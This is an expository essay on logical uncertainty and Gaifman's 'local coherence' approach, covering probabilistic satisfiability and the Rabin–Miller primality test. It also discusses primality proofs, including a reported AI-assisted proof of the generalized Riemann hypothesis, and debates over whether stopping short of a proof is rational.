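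It also rules out credences that the first version allowed in some earlier examples. In the first version, Rosa could have credence 0.9 in "if N is a multiple of 1,001, it is a multiple of 7", because four lines of the proof were missing from her pool. If we read "if A then B" as "not A, or B", all four lines are combinations of sentences she already has. The second version adds them to her pool and so requires her to have credence 1 in the conditional.

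The same happens with Levesque's puzzle. The second version automatically includes the overlooked sentence, "either Anne is married or she isn't", whenever it includes "Anne is married". Anyone who has the right conditional for each of the two cases must then be certain of the answer. Getting the puzzle wrong is therefore incoherent under the second version, though the first explains the mistake rather well.

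Frege's contradiction also appears sooner in the second version. The first version gave credence 0.5 to a sentence D for which the axioms implied both "if D then not D" and "if not D then D". The second version treats "if D then not D" as equivalent to "not D", and "if not D then D" as equivalent to D. Accepting both conditionals therefore makes both D and "not D" certain, and no assignment of probabilities is possible.

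The stronger version still allows doubt about long calculations. An intermediate result such as "the remainder at step 40,000 is 7" isn't a combination of sentences about other steps, so if it isn't in the pool, closing the pool under "and", "or" and "not" won't add it.

The extra strictness is useful when conditionalizing on E, which requires a credence in "A and E". The first version may leave that sentence out of the pool, in which case the rule gives no result, but the second version always includes it.

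### The size of the algebra

We can describe five coin tosses with the five sentences "toss 1 lands heads", "toss 2 lands heads" and so on. The most specific things we can say with them are the full sequences, such as heads, heads, tails, heads, tails. These 2^5 = 32 sequences are the atoms of the algebra, the possibilities that its sentences can't divide further.

Every other statement we can make amounts to a choice of atoms. "At least four heads" picks out six sequences, and "the first toss lands heads" picks out sixteen. Each atom is either in or out, so the algebra has 2^32 elements, or 4,294,967,296. In general, n independent sentences give 2^n atoms and 2^(2^n) elements. One sentence gives the four-element algebra of a single coin, and the poker player's two sentences give sixteen elements. With ten sentences, the number of elements has 309 digits.

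Local proofs make the algebra smaller. Rosa's three sentences would give eight atoms if they were independent, but the implications she accepts rule out four of them, such as the case where N is a multiple of 91 but not of 7. The algebra therefore has 16 elements instead of 256.

The burden is smaller than these totals suggest, because the credences in the atoms fix all the others. For five tosses, 31 numbers are enough, since the credences in the 32 atoms must add up to 1. But the number of atoms doubles with each additional independent sentence, so a reasoner with a hundred such sentences couldn't go through the atoms one by one.

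### How hard is it to tell whether credences are coherent?

A person may have credences in only a few sentences, rather than in every atom. These credences are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to the atoms would produce them. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the problem of probabilistic satisfiability. George Boole posed it in 1854, and others rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson brought it to AI researchers in 1986, as Finger (2019) recounts in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*.

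In one of Finger's examples, a doctor suspects that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three particular genes. Each gene turns up in 60% of patients. If every patient had at least two of the genes, the three percentages would add up to at least 200, but they add up to 180. The hypothesis and the data are therefore inconsistent, even though no single figure looks wrong.

Bruno de Finetti proved that someone's credences in a finite list of sentences are open to a Dutch book exactly when no assignment of probabilities fits them. So checking whether the second version permits given credences for the sentences in a pool is a probabilistic satisfiability problem, with credence 1 for the accepted axioms.

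Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) worked out how hard the problem is in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*. They proved that if any assignment fits a list of m credences, then some assignment that fits the list gives positive probability to at most m + 1 atoms. Someone who believes that a hundred credences are coherent can therefore support this with a list of at most 101 atoms and their probabilities, even if there are 2^100 atoms. Anyone can check the list by addition.

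NP is the class of problems whose positive answers have short, easily checked evidence of this sort. Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for all its cases would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. One reason is that when every credence is 1, it becomes the older problem of deciding whether a list of sentences can all be true together, which is known to be this hard.

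Georgakopoulos and his co-authors also proved that the problem stays NP-complete when each sentence on the list is an "or" of at most two simple parts, even though the older problem is easy for such sentences. Their proof uses graph colouring, which an exam timetable can illustrate. An exam officer knows that each exam will be in the morning, afternoon or evening, and for each exam she has credence 1/3 in each slot. She is certain that no exam occupies two slots and that no two exams with a student in common share a slot.

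Suppose a timetable with these properties exists. Moving every exam on by one slot gives a second timetable, and doing so again gives a third. Giving each of the three probability 1/3 reproduces all her credences. If no such timetable exists, her credences are incoherent, because any atom with positive probability would have to be such a timetable. She therefore can't know whether her credences are coherent without knowing whether the exams fit into three slots.

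In the first version, by contrast, her credences pass if the pool contains only these sentences and their negations, because the conditions compare only what she has written down. A computer can check this quickly by marking the sentences with local proofs and comparing the numbers.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give a fast method for some cases of the harder problem, where sentences have at most two parts and the links between the parts never form a loop. For the general problem, Finger describes column generation, which avoids writing out the whole table of atoms. The program starts with a handful of atoms and finds the probabilities that come closest to fitting. It then uses a solver for the older problem to look for another atom that would improve the fit, and repeats until the fit is exact or no atom would help.

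Such programs are in regular use. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) translates a problem about games into probabilistic satisfiability because algorithms and implementations for it already exist. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) uses the limit of m + 1 atoms to keep calculations manageable in a richer logic.

NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst cases, so it counts against the second version mainly when the pool is large. It doesn't explain the poker player's mistake, since she has only four atoms to consider.

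### Garber's new atoms

Daniel Garber had already presented a system much like the second version in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), where he tried to solve a puzzle about science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century before. If Einstein already had credence 1 in this evidence, conditionalizing on it would not have changed his credence in the theory. Yet the evidence plainly made him more confident in the theory.

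Garber's answer is that Einstein learned something else, namely that his theory implied the evidence. To represent this, we need credences between 0 and 1 in claims about logical implication. Garber thought we should want them anyway. Not knowing the smallest prime above a million, he wrote, should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

He starts with a language of simple sentences and their combinations under "and", "or" and "not". For each pair of sentences A and B in it, he adds a new sentence, "A implies B", and closes the language under the connectives again. The new sentence has no internal structure as far as the system is concerned. The probability rules treat it like "it will rain" and leave its credence free. Garber adds one condition to make it behave somewhat like an implication:

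Cr(A and B and "A implies B") = Cr(A and "A implies B")

In words, the case in which A is true and implies B, but B is false, gets credence 0. He proves that some probability function satisfies this condition and still gives every new sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

In his numerical example, a scientist is certain of the evidence, and has credence 0.4 in the theory and 0.4 that the theory implies the evidence. Her credence that both are true is 0.3. When she discovers the implication, her credence in the theory rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. So a logical discovery can confirm a theory through ordinary conditionalization.

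Gaifman doesn't think that this models limited resources. Nothing in Garber's system represents how much reasoning a person can do. Her credence in "A implies B" has no connection with the length of a proof, or with whether she has the sentences needed to write one. She could be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, and have credence 0.1 that A implies C. This satisfies Garber's condition, which makes her certain of "if A then C" but doesn't further constrain her credence in "A implies C". In Gaifman's system, the proofs available to a person determine which implications she must respect.

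Garber's system doesn't need to represent how hard an implication was to discover, because he uses it to describe what happens to a theory when someone discovers the implication. He compares the system to a pocket calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand.

### Tautologies too long to recognise

Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology in the language, however complicated. A tautology is a sentence that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" make true in all cases. Garber defended this requirement in advance by pointing out that it is far weaker than logical omniscience, since many logical truths aren't tautologies. Eells objects in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that the requirement is both too strong and too weak. The reasoner must be certain of even very complicated tautologies, but may doubt "Everything that is F is F",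 which is far easier to recognise than many of them. Garber's language counts that sentence as simple because it depends on the word "everything".

Eells thinks a rational person must recognise simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones, whichever branch of logic they belong to. He doesn't provide a measure of complexity, and he suggests that rationality might come in degrees, depending on how complicated a logical fact can be before the person misses it.

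The complaint about asking too little is easy to meet in Gaifman's second version. If we think everyone should be certain that everything that is F is F, we can make that sentence an accepted axiom. The complaint about asking too much still applies, because the second version also closes the pool under the connectives and so creates tautologies of every length.

How serious this is depends on how many sentences are in the pool. Skipper and Bjerring say that even a very sparse language gives rise to logical relations far beyond ordinary people. That seems too strong for a pool like the poker player's. A tautology that uses only A and H may run to ten pages, but its truth table has four rows, and a patient person could work through them. With thirty independent sentences, the table can have more than a billion rows. Garber's formal language has infinitely many simple sentences, so there is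 no limit on how large a tautology's truth table can be. Gaifman's pool is finite, and whoever sets up the model can keep it small.

### Would a smaller pool help?

Gaifman's defence is that if the second version credits a person with too much logical skill, we should choose a smaller, more realistic pool of sentences. A reasoner who can't cope with thirty sentences at once might manage six, which give at most 64 atoms to consider.

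This is a good answer to the objection about long tautologies, but it doesn't help the poker player. Any pool that contains A and H, however small, produces "A or H" and "A and H". To let her keep 30/52, we would have to remove either A or H from the pool. We could treat "the card is an ace or a heart" as a single unanalysed sentence in a pool that contains A but not H. But then she would have no opinion about whether the card will be a heart, when in fact she thinks the chance is one in four.

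So a defender of the second version must either call her incoherent or return to the first version and accept that people may be badly wrong about "or". Returning to the first version is attractive if her probability is 17/52, a slip many people would make. It is less attractive if her probability is 30/52, because a moment's thought about the numbers 4 and 13 would show that this is far too high.

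Elga and Rayo's simple model also requires 16/52, which they regard as a limitation. They expect that what is obvious to ordinary people is too messy for any concise mathematical description, and that different discussions call for different standards. On that view, we could judge a casual player by the first version and a casino that sets odds on the same card by the second.

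## The number 2^400 − 593: how likely is it to be prime after ten random tests?

Gaifman's main example is the question of whether t = 2^400 − 593, a number with 121 digits, is prime. In the 1970s the computer scientist Michael Rabin used t to demonstrate a new kind of primality test. The test relies on random choices and takes a small fraction of a second on a modern computer. It gives very good reason to think that t is prime, but it doesn't prove it. Gaifman wanted a theory in which "t is very probably prime" makes sense.

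### Witnesses

The test builds on a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. If n is prime and b is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. The notation for this is b^(n−1) ≡ 1 (mod n), which means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n. A remainder of n − 1 can therefore be written as −1.

Rabin's test also uses the fact that the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. If n is prime and x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, then n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Composite numbers can have extra square roots of 1. For example, 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, so 27 is a square root of 1 modulo 91.

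So if n is prime, b^((n−1)/2) must be 1 or −1, because its square is b^(n−1). For t and 91, the test computes only this power. (When n − 1 is a multiple of 4, it also looks at powers with smaller exponents.) If b^((n−1)/2) is neither 1 nor −1, n is composite, and b is called a witness to this.

For 91 the exponent is 45. Dividing 2^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so 2 is a witness. But 10^3 is one less than 1,001, which is 11 × 91, so 10^3 ≡ −1 and 10^45 = (10^3)^15 ≡ −1. So 91 passes the test with base 10 even though it is composite. Of the 90 possible bases, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not.

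Rabin proved that for every odd composite number n, at least three-quarters of the numbers from 1 to n − 1 are witnesses. A single witness proves that n is composite, although it doesn't reveal the factors. Testing one base takes little computation, because a computer can find the power needed for t by repeated squaring in fewer than 800 multiplications.

The bases need to be random. The number 11,111 is 41 × 271, but it passes with base 10 because 10^5 = 9 × 11,111 + 1, so 10^5 ≡ 1 (mod 11,111), and the exponent in the test, 5,555, is a multiple of 5. Someone who always used base 10 would get this number wrong every time. Any composite number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing with one random base, and at most a 1/4^k chance of passing with all of k independent random bases. For ten bases, that bound is 1 in 1,048,576.

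### Why the chance of error isn't 4^−k

By Rabin's theorem, a composite number passes k random tests with probability at most 4^−k. We want the probability that a number which has passed is composite, and this also depends on how common primes are among the numbers we might have tested. People often confuse the two probabilities and conclude that a number which has passed k tests has a probability of at most 4^−k of being composite.

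By the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896, there are roughly x/ln(x) primes below x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a large x, about one number in ln(x) is prime. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) points out that people who generate encryption keys can use the theorem to estimate how many random numbers they will have to try before they find a prime. The natural logarithm of 2^400 is about 277.3, so the proportion of numbers near t that are prime is about 1 in 277, or 0.0036.

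Among a million numbers of about this size, chosen at random, about 3,600 are prime, and all of these pass ten tests. The other 996,400 are composite. If each has the highest possible chance of passing, about 0.95 of them will pass on average. So about one in 3,800 of the numbers that pass is composite, which is far more than one in a million.

Gaifman's bound puts this reasoning in general form. Let p be the credence that t is prime before any tests. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes k tests with probability at most 4^−k. Conditionalizing on k passes gives

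Cr(t is prime, given k passes) ≥ p / (p + (1 − p)/4^k)

With p = 0.0036 and k = 10, the right-hand side is about 0.9997. The probability of error is at most 0.00026, which is 276 times the naive figure of 0.00000095.

| Tests passed | Naive probability of being prime | Lower bound when p = 0.0036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.9999990 | 0.99974 |
| 15 | 0.9999999991 | 0.9999997 |

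The naive figure is nearly right for someone who starts with even odds that t is prime. Correcting for a lower prior matters most after only a few tests. After one pass, Rabin's theorem still allows a substantial chance that t is composite. Each further pass divides the odds that t is composite by at least four, so about four more tests make up for the low prior.

### Most composite numbers fail more easily

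These figures assume that every composite number is as hard to detect as Rabin's theorem allows, but very few are. Of the 90 bases for 91, 18 fail to be witnesses. For 93, which is 3 × 31, only the bases 1 and 92 fail.

This has a large effect on the average error. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, consider a program that draws odd numbers of a fixed length at random, tests each one with random bases, and outputs the first to pass all its tests. For numbers with m binary digits and a single test, one of their upper bounds on the probability that the output is composite is m² × 4^(2−√m). If m is 400, as it is for t, this is about 1 in 430,000. So one test of a randomly drawn number gives better evidence that it is prime than ten tests do under Rabin's theorem alone.

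They also showed that, for numbers of at least 51 binary digits, the probability of error after k tests is at most 4^−k. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* extends this bound to all lengths of two or more binary digits. The popular claim is therefore true of randomly drawn odd numbers, although the usual argument for it is a fallacy. It holds because composite numbers with many non-witnesses are rare enough to make up for the scarcity of primes.

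*Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) gives average-case error bounds for a different test, the strong Lucas test, which previously had only worst-case bounds. It also gives better bounds for a program that first discards numbers with small prime factors.

Gaifman's figure of 0.9997 is thus very cautious if t is a typical number of its size. However, t is the largest prime below 2^400 rather than a random draw, and the natural way to find it is to test numbers downward from 2^400. This seems harmless, since there is no known reason why composite numbers just below 2^400 should be unusually hard for the test to detect. Someone who wanted to fool us, however, could pick a composite number with close to the maximum share of non-witnesses. Rabin's limit of 4^−k would still apply to each such number, but the prior of 0.0036 would not, because it describes typical numbers.

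### A pool that leaves out the proof

In the ordinary theory none of these calculations can even begin for someone who is certain of arithmetic, because the prior for "t is prime" has to be 0 or 1. Gaifman constructs a pool in which it can be 0.0036. The pool needs arithmetical vocabulary, such as "divides" and "prime", and statistical vocabulary for talking about random choices and proportions. It contains, among other things:

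- the evidence: "ten numbers below t were chosen at random, and none of them is a witness for t"
- the general statement: "no number greater than 1 and smaller than t divides t"
- a few instances of the general statement, such as "3 does not divide t" and "7 does not divide t".

Known theorems, including Rabin's, can be accepted axioms. The agent can accept the results of the ten calculations because a computer produced them.

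To prove the general statement by trial division, the agent would need an instance for every possible divisor, or at least every prime, up to the square root of t, which is about 2^200, or 1.6 × 10^60. The pool contains only a few of these instances, and the agent has no credence in those outside it, just as it has none in the omitted instances of "for all x, x + 0 = x".

A refutation could be much shorter than a proof. If t were composite, a single line giving two factors, followed by a long multiplication, would be enough, so the pool mustn't contain such a line either. An agent who has checked only a few small divisors can't tell which line to add, and so can't rule out that one exists. If the pool contains neither a proof nor a refutation, the credence that t is prime may lie strictly between 0 and 1.

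Local coherence permits a prior of 0.0036 but doesn't require it. A prior of 0.5 would satisfy the same conditions, as would one in a billion, though someone who started there could be sure after ten passes only that the probability is at least 0.001. The figure of 0.0036 comes from the further judgement that t should be treated as a typical number of its size. The limit of 4^−10 also requires more than the probability rules. The pool needs statistical vocabulary because the agent has to base their credence about a random choice on the known proportion of witnesses, just as someone who knows that three-quarters of the balls in an urn are red gives credence 3/4 to drawing a red one.

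The calculation also needs a credence in the sentence "t is prime and the ten bases are not witnesses". In the first version of Gaifman's system, we would have to add this sentence to the pool explicitly.

Whatever the agent can derive from "t is prime" must be at least as credible. By Fermat's theorem, if t is prime then 2^t ≡ 2 (mod t). If the pool contains a proof of that conditional, then after ten passes the agent's credence in 2^t ≡ 2 (mod t) must be at least 0.9997. It may be higher, because some composite numbers also satisfy this congruence. For instance, 341 = 11 × 31 is composite, but 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2^10 ≡ 1, which gives 2^340 ≡ 1 and 2^341 ≡ 2 (mod 341).

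The agent could also calculate the remainder when 2^t is divided by t directly, by repeated squaring. This takes a computer very little time. If the pool contained every line of that calculation, the agent's credence in the predicted remainder would be 1 or 0. A credence of 0 would force the credence that t is prime to 0 too. Without those lines, the agent's high credence is a prediction about the calculation's result.

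### The number in the envelope

Suppose a computer draws a number ξ at random from those near 2^400, prints it and seals it in an envelope. The name ξ carries no information about the number's digits, and someone who knows only how the computer drew it should have credence 0.0036 that ξ is prime. If the computer reports that ξ has passed ten random tests, that credence rises to at least 0.9997.

Ordinary probability theory can handle all of this. The possibilities are the different numbers that could be in the envelope, some of which are prime and some of which are not, just as a coin might land heads or tails.

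In the ordinary theory, we learn which number ξ is when we open the envelope and read "2^400 − 593". Our credence that ξ is prime must then jump to 1, because 2^400 − 593 is in fact prime. If it were composite, our credence would have to drop to 0. But most people would say they had learned hardly anything about whether the number was prime.

Gaifman's approach can agree with them. After the agent learns that ξ = t, "ξ is prime" and "t is prime" must have the same credence, because each follows from the other. But if the pool has no proof or refutation of "t is prime", that credence can still be what it was for "ξ is prime" before the envelope was opened. Opening the envelope leaves it unchanged if the agent can't infer anything about primality from the digits or from the expression "2^400 − 593".

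Sometimes the agent can deduce from the expression that the number is not prime. If the number were 2^400 − 592, it would obviously be even, and the agent's credence that it is prime would drop to 0. The same would happen with 2^400 − 1 for anyone who remembered how to factorise a difference of squares, since it equals (2^200 − 1)(2^200 + 1).

The expression "2^400 − 593" itself gives a little evidence about whether t is prime. Powers of 2 whose exponent is a multiple of 4 end in 6, so t ends in 3 and isn't a multiple of 2 or 5. Numbers that end in 3 are about two and a half times as likely to be prime as numbers in general. An agent who notices this should raise the prior from 0.0036 to 0.0090, and the bound after ten tests from 0.99974 to 0.99990. Checking that t isn't divisible by 3 or 7 would raise both a bit further.

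The question is trivial if we describe t as the largest prime below 2^400, since everyone can be certain that the largest prime below 2^400 is prime. But learning that t fits this description is as hard as learning that t is prime, and harder if we count the work of eliminating the candidates between t and 2^400. So whether an agent may doubt that a number is prime depends on how the agent describes the number and on which proofs about that description are in the pool.

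The ten bases raise the same issue. Before we see which base the computer chose, we can use the proportion of witnesses as a guide. Once we see it, whether that base is a witness is another question of arithmetic. The chance of 1/4 still applies if nothing about the base is special. It would not apply to someone who learned that the number being tested was 11,111 and the base was 10, and who saw why the number was certain to pass whether or not it was prime.

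### How to prove that t is prime

Lenstra writes in *Primality Testing* that if several attempts to prove a number composite have failed, there is good reason to suspect that it is prime, but someone still has to prove it. Proving that t is prime was no longer hard by 2004.

A proof that a number is prime needn't go through the possible divisors one at a time. For example, when divided by 97, 5^96 leaves remainder 1, 5^48 leaves 96, and 5^32 leaves 35. The only primes that divide 96 are 2 and 3, so if a smaller positive power of 5 left remainder 1, then 5^48 or 5^32 would too. Neither does, so the first 96 powers of 5 all leave different remainders. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 97, because multiplying any of them by enough further 5s gives remainder 1. Since there are 96 of them, they must be all the numbers from 1 to 96. None of those numbers therefore shares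 a factor greater than 1 with 97, so 97 is prime.

The base 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2^5 × 3 form a primality certificate, a short piece of data that lets anyone quickly check that a number is prime. But this kind of certificate for a number n requires the prime factors of n − 1. For t, that means factorising 2^399 − 297, which also has 121 digits. Lenstra notes that many older methods depend on factorising related numbers, and that factorising seems to be hard in general.

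Cohen and Lenstra (1984), in *Primality Testing and Jacobi Sums*, avoided this problem. They simplified a method that Adleman and Rumely had recently invented, and produced the first test that could routinely handle numbers with hundreds of digits, whatever their form. So mathematicians could have proved that t was prime twenty years before Gaifman wrote about it. Today free software can prove it on an ordinary computer in about a second.

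This complicates Gaifman's example. Leaving out most instances of "x does not divide t" blocks a proof by trial division, but not a proof of Cohen and Lenstra's kind, which establishes the general statement without those instances. So the pool must also leave out some lines of every other proof. This is easy to arrange in a model, and it is realistic for someone who has run only Rabin's test. But the agent's doubt then reflects what they have computed so far, not what they could compute in another second. Whether it is reasonable to stop at that point is a separate question.

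In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method for testing whether a number is prime that uses no random choices, relies on no unproved assumptions, and always finishes within a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits. The method, now called AKS, starts from the fact that if n is prime, every coefficient of (1 + X)^n except the first and last is a multiple of n. For example, (1 + X)^3 = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³. This fails for the composite number 4, because (1 + X)^4 contains the term 6X², and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Writing out (1 + X)^n for n = 2^400 − 593 is impossible, since it has more than 10^120 terms. AKS instead checks a limited number of similar identities after shortening the polynomials to a manageable length, and Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that these checks are enough to decide whether n is prime.

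Later methods differ greatly in speed. Shunia (2026), in *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence*, gives some of their running times in terms of L, the number of binary digits. An algorithm by Bernstein that makes random choices but still ends in a proof takes about L^4 steps. One by Lenstra and Pomerance that makes no random choices takes about L^6. Shunia's own test has an elegant main check, the single identity (1 + X)^n = 1 + X^n in a suitable algebra, but setting up the test can take about L^32 steps. For t, L is 400, so L^4 is about 26 billion and L^32 is about 10^83. These formulas describe how the work grows and leave out constant factors, so they don't predict actual running times. They do show that a test can guarantee a correct answer without being practical.

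Still, AKS means that every prime has a proof of reasonable length that a known procedure will find. Primality differs in this respect from some other questions in arithmetic. If we are unsure about a prime of a few hundred digits, a computer can always find the missing proof.

### The same test as a proof

In November 2026 Rabin's test became a way to prove that numbers are prime. The computer scientist Gary Miller had shown in the 1970s how to do this with a version that tries small bases in order instead of random ones, but his argument relied on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The hypothesis concerns functions that govern how evenly primes are spread among different remainders, such as the final digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

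The non-witnesses of a composite number n all belong to a collection in which the product of any two members, modulo n, is also a member. This collection contains at most half of the numbers below n that share no factor with n. If the hypothesis is true, the small primes are spread too evenly to all lie in such a collection, so at least one of them must be a witness. According to PrimePages' *Miller's test*, Eric Bach showed that if the hypothesis holds and n passes with every base below 2(ln n)², then n is prime.

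On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026) records the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, and two independently written checkers accepted the result. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. The theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions, which Miller's test needs.

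For t, 2(ln t)² is about 154,000. It is enough to test the prime bases below 154,000, because if b and c both give 1 or −1 when raised to the power (t − 1)/2, so does their product. There are about 14,000 of these primes, and each takes fewer than 800 multiplications, so the whole proof takes about 11 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Someone who had done all this in October 2026, when the hypothesis was still open, could use Bach's theorem and the 14,000 results in their pool to prove "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then t is prime". Their credence that t is prime then had to be at least as high as their credence in the hypothesis, but this argument did not require it to be 1. By December they could add the hypothesis to their accepted axioms, and their credence that t is prime had to be 1, even though none of the calculations about t had changed.

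They wouldn't need the 76,000 lines in their pool either, let alone the 17 million. Gaifman lets an agent accept a theorem that others have established, and this proof is a good example of why he has to. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers was 265 pages long, and it still took its main inequality from the computer version.

The result has little practical effect, and Key Material sums up its consequences for cryptography as "nothing at all". In a proposition attached to Bosma and van der Hulst's *Primality proving with cyclotomy*, Marc-Paul van der Hulst calculated that testing all the small bases could be faster than their method of proof only for numbers above 1,950 digits. The result also doesn't affect someone who tries ten random bases, because Rabin's theorem never depended on the hypothesis.

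It is also impractical for some very large numbers. In 2021 Ryan Propper and Serge Batalov found that the number consisting of 8,177,207 ones is a probable prime, but there is still no known proof that it is prime. Its natural logarithm is about 18.8 million, so Miller's method would require testing bases up to about 700 trillion, and even one test on a number this long takes a long time.

If we treat this number as typical of its size, its prior probability of being prime is about 1 in 18.8 million, and after ten passes with random bases the probability is at least about 0.05. But the number is a string of 8,177,207 ones, and because 8,177,207 is prime, every prime factor of the number must leave remainder 1 when divided by 2 × 8,177,207. It therefore has no prime factors below 16 million, which makes it about 30 times as likely to be prime as a typical number of its length and raises that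 lower bound to about 0.6. Testing with base 10 would add no evidence, because any string of ones whose length is a prime above 3, such as 11,111, passes with base 10 whether or not it is prime.

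## A thousand stones: is it rational to stop short of a proof?

Someone whose pool contains no proof may doubt whether a number is prime, but that doesn't mean they were right to stop before finding the proof. Gaifman defends stopping by comparing mathematics with an inquiry into physical objects.

Suppose someone has 1,000 stones, 20 of which are of a rare type. One test identifies the type with certainty but is expensive, while another is cheap and almost as reliable. In a second version, each stone has a number inscribed on it, and 20 of the numbers are prime. The first test is now a proof, and the second is a randomized test like Rabin's, which takes much less computation. Gaifman argues that anyone who accepts that a stone is very probably rare because it passed the cheap test should also accept that a number is very probably prime because it passed the randomized test.

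Suppose a gem dealer can buy a randomly picked stone for $100. It is worth $1,000 to her if it is rare and nothing otherwise. The sure test costs $10 and the cheap one costs 10 cents. A rare stone always passes the cheap test, and an ordinary stone passes with probability 1 in 1,048,576, the upper limit on the chance of error in ten rounds of Rabin's test.

Before any test, her credence that the stone is rare is 0.02, so the stone is worth $20 to her on average and she shouldn't pay $100 for it. If the sure test were the only one available, she should use it. One time in fifty it would let her make a profit of $900, so the test is worth $18 to her, which is more than the $10 it costs.

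If the stone has already passed the cheap test, her credence that it is rare is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/1,048,576) ≈ 0.99995

Only about one in 21,400 stones that pass is ordinary. The sure test could now save her at most the $100 she would waste on an ordinary stone, and on average it would save her about half a cent, so she should buy the stone without it.

The same calculation works for the numbered stones if the prices are the same, though the numbers would have to be far longer than Gaifman's 121-digit example for a proof to cost $10. But under the ordinary theory of probability, she should pay for neither a proof nor the cheap test. Her credence that each number is prime must already be 0 or 1, so she could learn nothing new from them.

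She could also spend $100 to give all 1,000 stones the cheap test. The 20 rare ones will pass, and the chance that at least one ordinary stone passes is at most about 1 in 1,070. If exactly 20 pass, they must be the rare ones. For the numbered stones, this amounts to a proof that those 20 numbers are prime, given the premise that exactly 20 of the 1,000 are. If the dealer accepts that premise and her pool contains the steps of the argument, local coherence requires her to be certain of the conclusion.

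### Is a number different from a stone?

A prime number couldn't have failed to be prime, but that doesn't mean a reasoner must be certain that it's prime before proving it. Many philosophers think that a diamond couldn't have been anything other than a diamond either, and nobody concludes that the dealer must be certain what a stone is before she tests it. Pettigrew gives the example of Stokely Carmichael, the civil rights activist who later took the name Kwame Ture. Carmichael and Ture couldn't have been two different people, but someone who has never heard of the change of name isn't irrational to think that they are. Pettigrew's explanation, which applies to arithmetic as well as to names, is that being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources and from a limited perspective.

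A better objection concerns evidence. Testing a mineral provides new information, but once the dealer has read the number and accepted the axioms of arithmetic, she already has everything a proof would use. Carnap defended the requirement of total evidence, that people should base their credences on all the evidence they have. If this includes everything that follows from their evidence, a dealer who stops short of a proof is ignoring part of hers.

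Gaifman amends the requirement to say that people should use their evidence as long as using it is cost-effective. This is plausible outside mathematics too. Suppose the dealer has forty boxes of old receipts, and one receipt records the mine that a stone came from. In one sense she has that evidence, but it would be foolish to read every receipt before pricing a cheap stone.

The usual reason for using all one's evidence also supports the amendment. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a choice never makes a person worse off on average, judged by their own probabilities. They can always ignore the result and choose as they would have anyway, and they gain if some possible result would change their choice. But this holds only for free evidence, and once the stone has passed the cheap test, the sure test costs $10 for an average gain of half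 a cent.

Pettigrew applies Good's theorem to logic to explain when someone deserves criticism for not having worked something out. He still thinks logical omniscience is a requirement for ideal agents, who have no limits on computation or storage and so give up nothing by making a deduction.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out whether a test is worth its price also takes time. If the dealer's time is worth $30 an hour, a few minutes of calculation cost more than the cheap test. She could first work out whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and the same question would arise about it, without end.

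A limited reasoner has to stop this series somewhere and act on habit, a rule of thumb or a hunch. Gaifman's approach can accept this, because local coherence concerns the credences a person has when they stop thinking, not the decision about when to stop. The same regress arises for the unmarked stones, and nobody takes it as a reason to reject the dealer's credence of 0.99995 there.

After a stone passes the cheap test, the sure test saves her on average 1/21,400 of the stone's price, so it is worth $10 only if the stone costs more than about $214,000. She can apply that threshold to every such stone without repeating the calculation until the prices or the tests change.

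### Levi: a proof fulfils a commitment

Isaac Levi's view implies that the two kinds of stone call for different treatment. He set out his general position in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999), before he replied to Gaifman's paper. There he treats a state of full belief as a commitment to everything that follows from it. In his example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked this out. When he does work it out, he comes closer to fulfilling his commitments but doesn't change them.

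Levi says that people fall short of their commitments because of poor memory, limited computing capacity or emotional disturbance. In his view, they still have those commitments and are obliged to take steps to do better.

His rules for probability follow the same pattern. He represents a person's credences by a set of probability functions, which allows for indecision, but every function in the set must give probability 1 to whatever follows from the person's full beliefs. So if the number on the dealer's stone is prime and she fully believes the axioms of arithmetic, she is committed to credence 1 that it is prime. The hypothesis that it is composite contradicts her full beliefs, so it is not what Levi calls a serious possibility for her.

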